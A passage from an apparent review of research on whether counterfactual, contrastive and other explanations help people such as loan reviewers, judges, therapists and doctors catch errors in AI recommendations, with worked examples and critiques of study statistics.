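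Ibrahim and colleagues scored each forecast as 1 − (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast as a probability and *o* is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A participant who answered 7 out of 10 for someone who did not reoffend gets 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The model averaged 0.80. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the unaided group's score and the model's score each group closed. The unaided group's score is derived from the other figures.

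| Shown with the defendant's profile | Average prediction score | Share of the gap to the model closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | about 0.71 | 0% |
| Model's score | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any input | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change only age, past convictions and the seriousness of the charge | 0.74 | 38% |
| Score and the full list of attributions | 0.76 | 54% |
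| Score and the top attribution in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |

Seeing the score helped, but none of the four groups that also saw an explanation did significantly better than the group that saw only the score, and all four closed slightly less of the gap. The results were also poor in absolute terms, since someone who answered 5 for every defendant would have got 0.75.

The one exception was in the cases that matter most here, those of defendants whom the model had misclassified. When Ibrahim and colleagues analysed these cases separately, people who saw the more varied counterfactuals made significantly better forecasts than people who saw only the score. No other explanation had this effect.

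Participants could also produce this pattern by moving every risk estimate towards the middle, without knowing which ones are wrong. Suppose the model gives a defendant an 80% risk and a participant lowers it to 60%. If the defendant doesn't reoffend, the participant scores 0.64 and the model 0.36. If he does, the participant scores 0.84 and the model 0.96. When 80% of such defendants reoffend, the model averages 0.84 and the participant 0.80. The participant therefore outscores the model on its errors but scores worse overall.

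The group with varied counterfactuals did better on the cases the model got wrong but no better overall, so it probably did worse on the cases the model got right. We would expect this if the counterfactuals had made people more doubtful of the model in general. Some participants may have spotted real errors, but the result is only weak evidence of that.

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured the model's influence on each forecast, with a formula from earlier work:

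influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *p* is the participant's forecast, *b* is the average forecast that the unaided group made for the same defendant, and *r* is the model's forecast. If the unaided average is 0.4, the model gives 0.7 and the participant answers 0.5, the influence is 0.1 / 0.3, or about a third. A value of 0 means the participant's forecast matched the unaided average, and 1 means it matched the model's.

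The result becomes meaningless when the model and the unaided group nearly agree. If *b* is 0.48 and *r* is 0.50, a forecast of 0.60 has an influence of 6. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore left out cases where *b* and *r* differed by less than 0.05. A harder problem is that *b* comes from other people. In the first example, a participant who would have answered 0.7 unaided gets an influence of 1, although the model didn't influence her.

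They used this measure to test calibration, meaning whether people relied on the model more when it was more accurate on the defendants they happened to see. People did so in all five groups that saw the score, including the group without explanations, so the effect can't be attributed to the explanations.

Participants also rated the model's accuracy and fairness afterwards. Accuracy ratings tracked the model's actual accuracy only in the group with varied counterfactuals, and fairness ratings tracked its actual fairness only in the group with full attributions. Neither result is very solid, because they were the only two successes at the 5% level in 20 tests of people's judgment (excluding calibration), and chance alone would produce about one.

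The results on race are hard to interpret. In every group that saw the score, participants adjusted it downwards more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 with the score alone and 0.59 with varied counterfactuals, apparently in points on the ten-point scale. One participant wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would be somewhat racist and corrected for it. But the model's influence did not differ significantly by race, and no explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in participants' own false alarms. People who saw counterfactuals made larger adjustments, but there is no sign that their forecasts became fairer.

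Several participants disliked the counterfactuals. One objected that they showed how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it decided as it did. Others found them far-fetched because they included extreme ages or unrelated crimes. DiCE had generated them at random, so they weren't the nearest ones. Closer counterfactuals might have been more useful.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four types of explanation, including counterfactuals, on two tasks, predicting reoffending and identifying forest cover. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong, even on reoffending, which laypeople know something about. Explanations that listed each input's contribution did better on that task.

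### Explaining why not the other answer

A contrastive explanation gives the reviewer the reasons the system chose one answer over a named alternative. Unlike a counterfactual, it doesn't change the facts of the case. For our loan applicant, it would explain why "refuse" is better than "approve" given her actual income and late payments. When there are only two possible answers, the two kinds of explanation differ little, because whatever would have to change for an approval is also a reason for the refusal.

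In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 participants to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional people with various goals, fitness levels and preferences. For a 62-year-old woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, the simulated AI suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed the merits of pilates, while the contrastive one mentioned that many people would choose resistance training and explained that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted this likely human choice with a second model trained on laypeople's answers.

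Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with the AI, which was right on ten of them, and then five more alone. Performance on the last five, adjusted for performance on the first five, measured what people had learned.

| Condition | Correct with the AI present | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct afterwards, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
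| Contrast with a likely human answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own earlier answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely human answer taught people significantly more than ordinary explanations did. They did not significantly change over-reliance, or accuracy while the AI was present. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help got only 14% of the answers right, compared with 29% for people working alone. Across all the AI conditions, the figures imply that participants followed about 73% of the right suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones, a difference of only about 16 percentage points. They would have got 71% of the answers right by accepting every suggestion.

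Part of this failure comes from how the researchers created the errors. To make the AI wrong, they had it suggest the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake, and the contrastive explanation compared it with their next most likely mistake. Participants therefore saw a comparison of two wrong answers that left out the other five options, including the right one. A loan reviewer doesn't have this problem, because the only options are "approve" and "refuse", so a contrast between them always includes the correct answer. Because the AI suggested common mistakes, some participants would have given its wrong answer without its help, so 58% overstates how many it misled.

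Earlier studies found that people accept fewer wrong AI suggestions if they commit to an answer first. In this experiment, people who did so and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs still accepted 59% of its wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that criticism of a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of committing first. If so, explanations that respond to the reviewer's reasoning could be worse than generic ones when the system is wrong.

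Other experiments find that people can learn from these explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe a study by Warren and others in which laypeople learned from examples to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit. After training with counterfactual explanations, they got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 61.4% after causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. Celar and Byrne (2023) compared the two types of explanation on drink-driving and chemical safety. Participants found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations. The counterfactuals made participants' own decisions more accurate, but did not make them better at predicting the AI's decisions.

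This may matter to a bank, since a reviewer who learns more about lending should be able to catch more errors later. But Buçinca and colleagues tested people minutes after the lesson, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking also learned more from the contrasts, so the benefit may be smallest for the reviewers who most need to change how they think.

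### Giving people reasons to doubt

A bank could also warn its reviewers directly, by listing reasons the recommendation may be wrong for this applicant. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested such counter-explanations with laypeople answering school science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. Unlike counterfactuals, counter-explanations don't change any inputs. For example, a counter-explanation might accept bronchitis as the most likely diagnosis but mention circumstances in which it would be wrong.

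Participants answered each of 30 questions alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers counted over-reliance only where a participant had first disagreed with the AI. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and to 8% when it was lower.

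The researchers then showed some participants counter-explanations on every question, and others only when their last trust rating was above 8. At these high levels of trust, the second approach reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%, depending on the task, compared with showing none. Final accuracy rose by 8 to 20%, so people weren't just rejecting good advice along with bad. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, highly trusting people who always saw them did worse than those who never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read counter-explanations less closely when they appear every time.

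This is the best evidence in the section that an explanation can make people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. But the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each condition of each task. Another weakness is that reading counter-explanations may lower a person's later trust ratings, so the high-trust answers in the two groups may not come from comparable people.

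A bank would find the method hard to copy. Participants learned after every question whether the AI had been right, but a loan reviewer waits months or years to find out, and never does for applicants the bank refuses. The method also requires measuring how much the reviewer trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour, with little success, so the bank would have to keep asking reviewers.

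### Ranges and sliders

Two recent experiments changed the counterfactuals themselves. In the first, reported in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated Dutch house prices. They saw an AI's price with no explanation, with feature attributions, with a counterfactual that gave a single value for each input, or with one that gave ranges. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the AI to price it 50,000 lower.

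On the first 20 houses, people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than people without explanations, while people in the other two groups did not. But the groups with explanations did not differ significantly from one another, and the result for single values narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.079). The experiment therefore doesn't show that ranges beat single values, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that they are superior. It also doesn't overturn the 2023 experiment, which found no overall gain from single-valued counterfactuals over the bare score.

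The people who saw ranges also may not have understood the AI any better. On the next 20 houses, participants predicted the AI's price before seeing it, and no group was better at this than any other. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants answered far more questions about a loan model correctly when they had ranges.

For the last 30 houses, participants chose whether to submit the AI's estimate or their own. The group that had seen ranges chose the AI's more often than the group without explanations, but only when everybody could see all of the house's details. This probably helped them on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. Greater reliance on the AI could also explain the better estimates on the first 20 houses. People who are usually less accurate than the AI can improve by moving closer to its price every time,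 even though they will also follow it when it is badly wrong. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra reliance was warranted, because they did not vary the AI's accuracy.

The other experiment let some people adjust how the software generated counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students half an hour to work out which of five unnamed inputs affected a model's output. All of them could request as many counterfactuals as they liked. Some also had sliders to make an input less likely to change or to exclude it. The software set the sliders at random for others, and the rest had fixed settings.

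Students who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they did not understand the model better. Average scores out of ten were 7.4 with control and 7.7 with either random or fixed settings. Control also made the work more frustrating and mentally demanding. Students with fixed settings were the most likely to feel that they understood the algorithm, though their answers were no better. The study did not test whether sliders help people find errors, because students had no decisions to approve or overturn. A reviewer who already suspects a particular entry might benefit more from sliders than a student exploring without a hypothesis.

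### Do counterfactuals make people think harder?

Counterfactual explanations might help people catch errors by forcing them to think analytically. To understand "one fewer late payment would have meant approval", a reader has to picture two versions of the file and compare them. If this led to careful review, we would expect people to spend longer on each case, find it more demanding and accept fewer wrong recommendations.

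There is little sign that counterfactual explanations make people put in more effort. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference in how long their groups took. People given single-valued counterfactuals took an average of 87 seconds longer over 70 houses than people given no explanations. In the exercise study, contrastive explanations were no more mentally demanding than ordinary ones and did not reduce over-reliance. Students in the slider study did put in more effort, but at least some of it went into learning to use the sliders.

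Some of the benefit of written counter-explanations may come from interrupting people before they answer. In a version of the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made highly trusting participants wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. These participants relied on the AI more appropriately and answered more accurately, even though it gave no reasons for or against its answer.

Forcing people to think also has a drawback when it makes them more sceptical in general. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which measures such as a forced wait led people to accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. A counterfactual doesn't force a wait, so a busy reviewer can skip it.

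### When is it worth checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues theorize instead that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking the system is worth the effort. Accepting an answer takes almost no effort, while checking it takes time and concentration and helps only if the answer is wrong. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people may as well ignore it.

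In one experiment, participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no difference in small and medium ones. Solving such a large maze alone is tedious, but following a highlighted route is easy. The researchers had also expected an effect in medium mazes but found none, so the route may have to save a lot of effort to reduce over-reliance.

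Later studies also supported the theory. Routes that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace for themselves. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The five studies involved 731 people in total.

The theory accounts for many of the disappointing results above. To check a defendant's risk score, a participant has to judge how dangerous the defendant is, and a counterfactual about a younger defendant doesn't make that easier. The exercise explanations compared two options and left people to work out the rest. The maze is an unusually favourable case because the mistake is visible in the explanation itself.

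### What a counterfactual could reveal about a loan

Some counterfactuals expose a model's mistakes by themselves. One participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study noticed that the algorithm would have given a defendant a lower risk score if he had had more juvenile charges. A loan reviewer might similarly learn that the model would have approved an application if there had been two more late payments, and would see at once that something is wrong with the model. But a search for the smallest change that leads to approval may never produce this example if a small rise in income would also lead to approval. The reviewer would be more likely to find it among several varied counterfactuals, which were the only kind that helped with the model's errors in the 2023 study.

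More often the model's rule looks sensible, and the reviewer has to check the entries. Suppose 10 of every 100 refusals rest on a single wrong entry, each file has five entries, and comparing one entry with the applicant's documents takes three minutes.

| What the reviewer checks in 100 refused files | Minutes spent | Errors found | Minutes per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every entry | 1,500 | 10 | 150 |
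| The entry in the counterfactual, if it is the wrong one in half of the bad files | 300 | 5 | 60 |
| The entry in the counterfactual, if it is the wrong one in a fifth of the bad files | 300 | 2 | 150 |

In the second row, the counterfactual makes checking much less work, although the reviewer misses half the errors. In the third row, it is no better than picking an entry at random. Its usefulness depends on whether the entries it names are more likely than others to contain the mistake that caused the refusal.

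Counterfactual explanations may help people catch recording errors, because with suitable scaling the nearest counterfactual gives the most likely set of such errors. They work less well for large mistakes, particularly in approvals. For example, the two-input lender gives two points per $10,000 of income, subtracts three per late payment and approves at 5 points. If an applicant with no late payments earns $9,000 a year but a clerk types $90,000, the lender scores her at 18 and approves her, when it should have scored her at 1.8 and refused her.

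Suppose that $10,000 of income and one late payment each count as one unit of distance, and that the software may change only one input at a time. The nearest refusal is then five late payments away, so the screen would show the reviewer that the lender would have refused the applicant if she had missed five payments. This is true, but it makes the approval look safe, and a larger typing error would make it look even safer. It also directs the reviewer's attention to late payments instead of the mistyped entry.

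A counterfactual also can't mention the applicant's new job, which the model doesn't use, so the reviewer has to look for such facts in the documents. The experiments differ most from a bank in what reviewers could check. A loan officer has payslips, bank statements and a telephone, while participants had little or nothing to check the inputs against, and most of the errors they had to catch were bad predictions made from accurate information. A much fairer test of counterfactuals would give reviewers such documents, plant wrong entries in some of the files, and compare counterfactuals with the recommendation alone.

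## How do professionals respond to counterfactual explanations?

Professional reviewers know things that online participants don't, such as what a healthy arm movement looks like or why people miss court dates. This could make counterfactuals more useful to them, because they can tell whether a model's rule makes sense. Few researchers have tested this. One small experiment measured how counterfactuals changed therapists' decisions, and one set of interviews recorded how judges reacted to them. Larger studies of doctors used other kinds of explanation, but they show how expertise and format affect reliance.

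### Therapists judging stroke patients

Therapists assess stroke patients partly by watching them move. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years of experience, and ten students with none to do this from videos. In each video, a patient raised a hand to the mouth as if drinking. Participants judged how fully the arm moved and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for instance by leaning.

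Participants first judged each video alone, then saw an AI's assessment with an explanation and gave a final answer. For eight decisions, the explanation was a feature attribution, a chart of the three measurements that most influenced the AI's assessment. For another eight, participants saw the same kind of chart plus written counterfactuals from DiCE. One gave the decreases in two measurements of the shoulder and elbow that would change the AI's assessment from a full range of motion to a limited one.

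Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. They also compared people's final answers with their unaided ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of real problems that are reported, up to a maximum of 100. The table shows how much people's scores fell when the AI was wrong, and how often they accepted its assessments.

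| | Therapists | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 points lost when the AI was wrong, with attributions | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| F1 points lost when the AI was wrong, with counterfactuals added | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Wrong assessments accepted, with counterfactuals added | 11 fewer (of 35) | 28 fewer (of 50) |
| Right assessments accepted, with counterfactuals added | 6 fewer (of 21) | 4 fewer (of 30) |

The 21% is the net gain in correct decisions, not a measure of over-reliance as defined here. People newly rejected 39 wrong assessments but also 10 right ones, which left 29 more correct decisions out of 136. Over-reliance fell by 46 percentage points, but the share of right assessments they followed also fell by 20 points.

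The therapists' results look like a general loss of trust in the AI. With counterfactuals, they accepted 17 fewer assessments, of which 11 were wrong and 6 were right. We would expect about this split if their acceptance had dropped by the same number of percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, because Lee and Chew had chosen cases so that the AI was wrong in five out of every eight. The therapists made five more correct decisions only because of this choice of cases.

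The students seem to have been more selective. They accepted 32 fewer assessments with counterfactuals, and 28 of those were wrong, compared with the 20 we would expect if acceptance had dropped equally for right and wrong assessments. But this is hard to reconcile with their F1 scores. The harm from wrong assessments shrank by only four F1 points, far less than it should have if counterfactuals had made students reject 56 percentage points more of them. Perhaps the students already did better on the videos in the counterfactual condition before they saw any explanation, but we can't be sure, because F1 points and percentages of decisions aren't interchangeable. The F1 comparison is probably fairer, because it accounts for each group's unaided answers, and it suggests a small benefit.

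Even if we accept the counts, a more accurate AI would reverse the result. If people reacted the same way to 100 assessments, 90 of them right, counterfactuals would lead therapists to reject 3 more wrong assessments and 26 more right ones, and students to reject 6 more wrong ones and 12 more right ones. The extra rejections of wrong and right assessments would be equal if the AI was right about 52% of the time for therapists and about 81% for students. People would probably react differently to a better AI, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a display that helped with a mostly wrong AI will also help with a mostly right one.

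The same problem affects the trust ratings. Participants gave the system an average of 73.78 out of 100 with attributions and 45.20 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better calibrated because the AI was right only 37.5% of the time. If it had been right in seven of the eight cases, the higher rating would have been closer to its accuracy. Participants also found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, so dislike may explain some of the lower trust.

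Counterfactuals increased the time participants spent on each decision from 57 to 75 seconds. Participants had more text to read, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean they thought harder about the patient.

### Judges and the defendant in front of them

The Public Safety Assessment is one of the pretrial risk scores that US courts use. It combines nine facts: the defendant's age, the current charge and seven details of past contact with the courts. It scores the risks of a new arrest and of a missed court date, each from 1 to 6, and can add a warning flag for violence. Each court then uses its own table to convert the results into a recommendation, such as release with a monthly phone call or with electronic monitoring.

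In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed counterfactuals for this tool to eight sitting judges in two states, all from districts that used it. In video calls of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding the cases of invented defendants modelled on real records. After each decision, they saw counterfactuals and could change their minds. They completed an average of 4.4 cases each.

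With only nine inputs, the researchers could generate these counterfactuals by trying every possible change to a single fact and listing the ones that altered the recommendation, without a search algorithm. One box on the screen showed changes that would make the recommendation less restrictive, and another showed changes that would make it more restrictive.

At first, the judges almost always thought that these changes had really happened. One judge asked whether a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. Others asked what the new pending charge was, which didn't exist. Boxes that pointed in opposite directions confused them further, since the two sets of changes couldn't both be true of the same defendant. Yacoby and colleagues warn that in a real court, a judge who detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process.

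Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them. They saw no reason to change their decisions, since the defendant was still the same person. After seeing this with the first four judges, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea correctly, but they still misread the counterfactuals in the actual cases and then ignored them.

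Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training contributed to this. Judges often reason counterfactually about people's actions, for example by asking whether a victim would have been hurt if a driver had been more careful. They rarely ask how software would have scored the driver if he had a different criminal record.

The judges had a point, though, because a counterfactual contains no new facts about the defendant, and they had already made a decision about him. Several also said they gave the score little weight compared with the charge and the defendant's record, so an explanation of it would be of little use to them. These statements may be unreliable, because people often underestimate how much an algorithm influences them, and some of these same judges said they deferred to the recommendation in certain cases. One believed the court had asked judges to follow it.

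### The jump that made a judge suspicious

One judge did see a use for counterfactuals. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, the judge would ask someone to explain why the tool was so sensitive.

This is a sensible reason for suspicion. If one more missed court date causes that jump, two nearly identical defendants would receive very different treatment, so at least one of the recommendations is probably inappropriate. A smaller jump would be less worrying, because any system with a few fixed categories has to place some similar defendants in different ones.

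But the jump doesn't show which recommendation is wrong. This judge first thought the original might not be restrictive enough, though the harsher one might equally be excessive. A judge who always assumed the original was too lenient would treat the defendant more severely because of something he hadn't done.

The same judge could also imagine using counterfactuals to decide what to ask about. If an old missed court date affected the recommendation, the judge might ask about it at the hearing, learn that the defendant had since gone through treatment and turned his life around, and give the missed date less weight. This would work much better in a courtroom, where lawyers can supply the missing information, than when a judge decides from written documents alone. It is similar to a loan officer checking the entry that a counterfactual names, except that here the entry may be accurate but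 still misleading.

Eight judges and one screen design are a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole profession. Yacoby and colleagues didn't measure whether the judges made good decisions, so we can't tell whether ignoring the counterfactuals helped or harmed the defendants. But the misunderstanding was very consistent, even though the judges had an average of 16 years on the bench.

### Explanations that fit existing work

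Yacoby and colleagues recommend designing explanations around the reasoning professionals already use. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried this with child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county was introducing a model that used 461 inputs to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20.

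Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors over a year. They observed that a team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on a case, much of it identifying and weighing facts that raise or lower the likelihood of abuse. For instance, a very young child is more vulnerable, while a mother's efforts to keep an aggressive partner away from her children count as protective.

The researchers built five displays to accompany the score and ran user studies with 13 experts and 12 non-experts. They concluded that feature attributions were the most useful for this work. This makes sense because a list of inputs that raised or lowered the score looks much like the list screeners already make, whereas using a counterfactual would first require them to imagine a different family.

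An explanation that fits people's habits may not help them catch errors. Lee and Chew's participants also found attributions more useful than counterfactuals. When they had only attributions, they trusted the system more but accepted more of its wrong assessments. Attributions might help screeners notice that the model left out something important, such as a grandmother who looks after the child, but they might also make a wrong score more convincing by giving familiar reasons for it.

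Screeners would not learn from either attributions or counterfactuals what is likely to happen if they investigate a family or if they don't. Zytek and colleagues list unclear consequences among common problems with machine learning tools, and suggest cost-benefit analysis or records of past decisions and their results as remedies.

### Does expertise protect people from bad explanations?

Two larger studies, published in medical journals in 2026, tested explanations of diagnoses and show when professionals accept wrong advice. Neither tested counterfactuals, so we can't infer from them whether doctors would use counterfactuals better than judges did.

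*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 laypeople tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in photographs of skin. It is a preprint of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how AI help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

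| What laypeople saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

With every display, a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy about 1.6 or 1.7 times as much as a right prediction raised it. Written explanations increased both effects by roughly the same proportion, so they seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling when to follow it. People still benefited on average, because the AI was right five times out of six.

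The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Without AI help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and the AI's wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience to bad advice, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who follows bad advice and replaces one wrong diagnosis with another gets the same score. The physicians' bigger problem was under-reliance, since even with help their first answer was right only about a third of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases.

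A fairer test of expertise compares the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, which supports the idea that experience offers some protection. But one of the measures exaggerates the difference. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they answered incorrectly every time the AI was wrong. If these cases were of average difficulty, a physician who ignored the AI would get two of them wrong about 78% of the time, and so would usually meet that definition. Students, being less skilled, would count as deferential even more often.

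In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Zewe writes for MIT that clinicians performed best with a bare prediction. In the preprint, the bare prediction helped physicians most and the written explanation least, but the 8.1-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that doctors do better without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, and that the improvement was unrelated to their level of experience. The explanations in both studies were not counterfactual.

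### A list of diagnoses or a chain of reasons

The format of an explanation can also affect how experts respond to errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. Others saw output from the language model GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possibilities with a short justification for each), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

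Radiologists diagnosed most accurately with the step-by-step format, 12.2 percentage points better than with no AI and 7.2 points better than with the bare diagnosis. The table shows how often they followed the model's first choice. It gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases with correct explanations from cases with incorrect ones.

| Format | First choice correct | Correct first choices followed | Wrong first choices followed |
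| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. That may be true compared with the ranked list, but radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw almost no explanation. Their advantage over that group must have come mainly from following correct advice more often and receiving slightly better advice.

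The model's accuracy changed with the format, which complicates every comparison here. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats. They object that this excludes the cases where the model's help matters most, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. With 20 patients, each format had only four to seven wrong first choices, so one persuasive mistake could shift these percentages a lot.

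Radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses followed most of the wrong first choices, even though such a list, called a differential diagnosis, is a standard medical tool for keeping other possibilities in mind. Spitzer and colleagues point to older research which found that people shown a list of possible causes tend to overlook causes missing from it, so a list of five diagnoses can look complete even when it omits the right one.

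The list resembles the contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment, which didn't reduce over-reliance either. Radiologists know far more about their subject than those participants did, but they still had trouble when they couldn't choose the alternatives themselves.

### Judging a case and predicting a label

Participants in many online experiments only have to predict an answer that the researchers already know. An explanation counts as successful if it helps them guess correctly, whether or not they had a view of the case beforehand.

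Professionals often start with a view of their own. Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a layperson may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. Counterfactuals are poorly suited to this check. A therapist who thinks a patient is leaning wants to know whether the AI detected that, and a counterfactual about elbow angles may not tell them. To form an independent view, a professional also needs to see the case before the recommendation, which a loan reviewer usually can't do.

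A doctor can get more information by examining the patient and asking about symptoms, just as a loan officer can consult payslips. The physicians in the dermatology study, however, had only a photograph.

A judge's decision can depend on how serious a future crime would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the risk score correctly gives a man accused of domestic violence a low probability of another arrest. A judge might still impose strict conditions because another attack, however unlikely, could kill someone. If the man is never arrested again, an experiment that scored the judge on predicting arrests would count this as wrongly rejecting good advice. But the judge may have given more weight to the victim's safety, which a counterfactual about the man's criminal record doesn't address.

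## How can a system predict what an action would cause?

Developers can train a model to recognise melanoma in photographs because a biopsy gives them the correct diagnosis for each one, whatever anybody predicted beforehand. Predicting what an action would cause is harder, because people only see the result of the action they took. If a bank gives a struggling borrower a payment plan with temporarily lower instalments and she repays her loan, nobody can find out whether she would have repaid without the plan.

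Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes, the results the same person would have under each available action. Let *Y*(1) be 1 if a borrower would default with a payment plan and 0 if she would not, and define *Y*(0) the same way for no plan. The causal effect of the plan on her is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). If she would default only without the plan, the effect is −1.

*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2021) treats each past record as a person's characteristics, the action chosen, and the outcome that followed. No record includes the outcome of an action that wasn't chosen, so even a huge dataset doesn't contain the causal effect for any one person. At best, it lets us estimate the average effect among similar people.

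The missing outcomes also make a forward-looking explanation hard to check. If a screen shows a borrower's predicted risk of default with and without a plan, the bank can later compare only one of those predictions with whether she defaulted.

### When past records are enough

The most reliable way to estimate an average effect is to choose the action at random. If the bank tossed a coin to decide whether each borrower got a plan, the borrowers with and without plans would otherwise be alike on average, and a large difference in defaults would have to come from the plans. But Jo and colleagues note that such trials are often unethical, impractical or too slow. Developers therefore tend to use records of decisions that people made for their own reasons.

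These records can stand in for an experiment only if three conditions hold. First, among borrowers whose files look the same, the choice of who got a plan must have nothing to do with who was likely to repay. Second, the records must contain similar cases under each option. If every severely distressed borrower got a plan, the bank has no evidence of how such people manage without one. Third, "payment plan" must mean one thing. If some plans halved the instalments and others merely delayed them by a month, the estimate is an average over both and may be wrong for each.

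Lenders often lack similar cases under each option. The two-input lender from earlier refuses everyone who scores below 5, so it has never seen what happens when it lends to someone with an income of $40,000 and two late payments. If the screen shows an expected loss of $900 for lending to her, the model must have extrapolated from people with higher scores. This is a problem because a reviewer who is considering overturning a refusal needs that forecast.

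A developer can count the cases under each option. Unrecorded reasons are a worse problem because, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge, there is no practical way to rule them out.

### A payment plan that looks harmful

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers in financial difficulty. Half were mildly distressed and half severely, and staff gave plans mostly to the severely distressed borrowers.

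| Borrowers | Defaults with a plan | Defaults without a plan | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildly distressed | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | −10 points |
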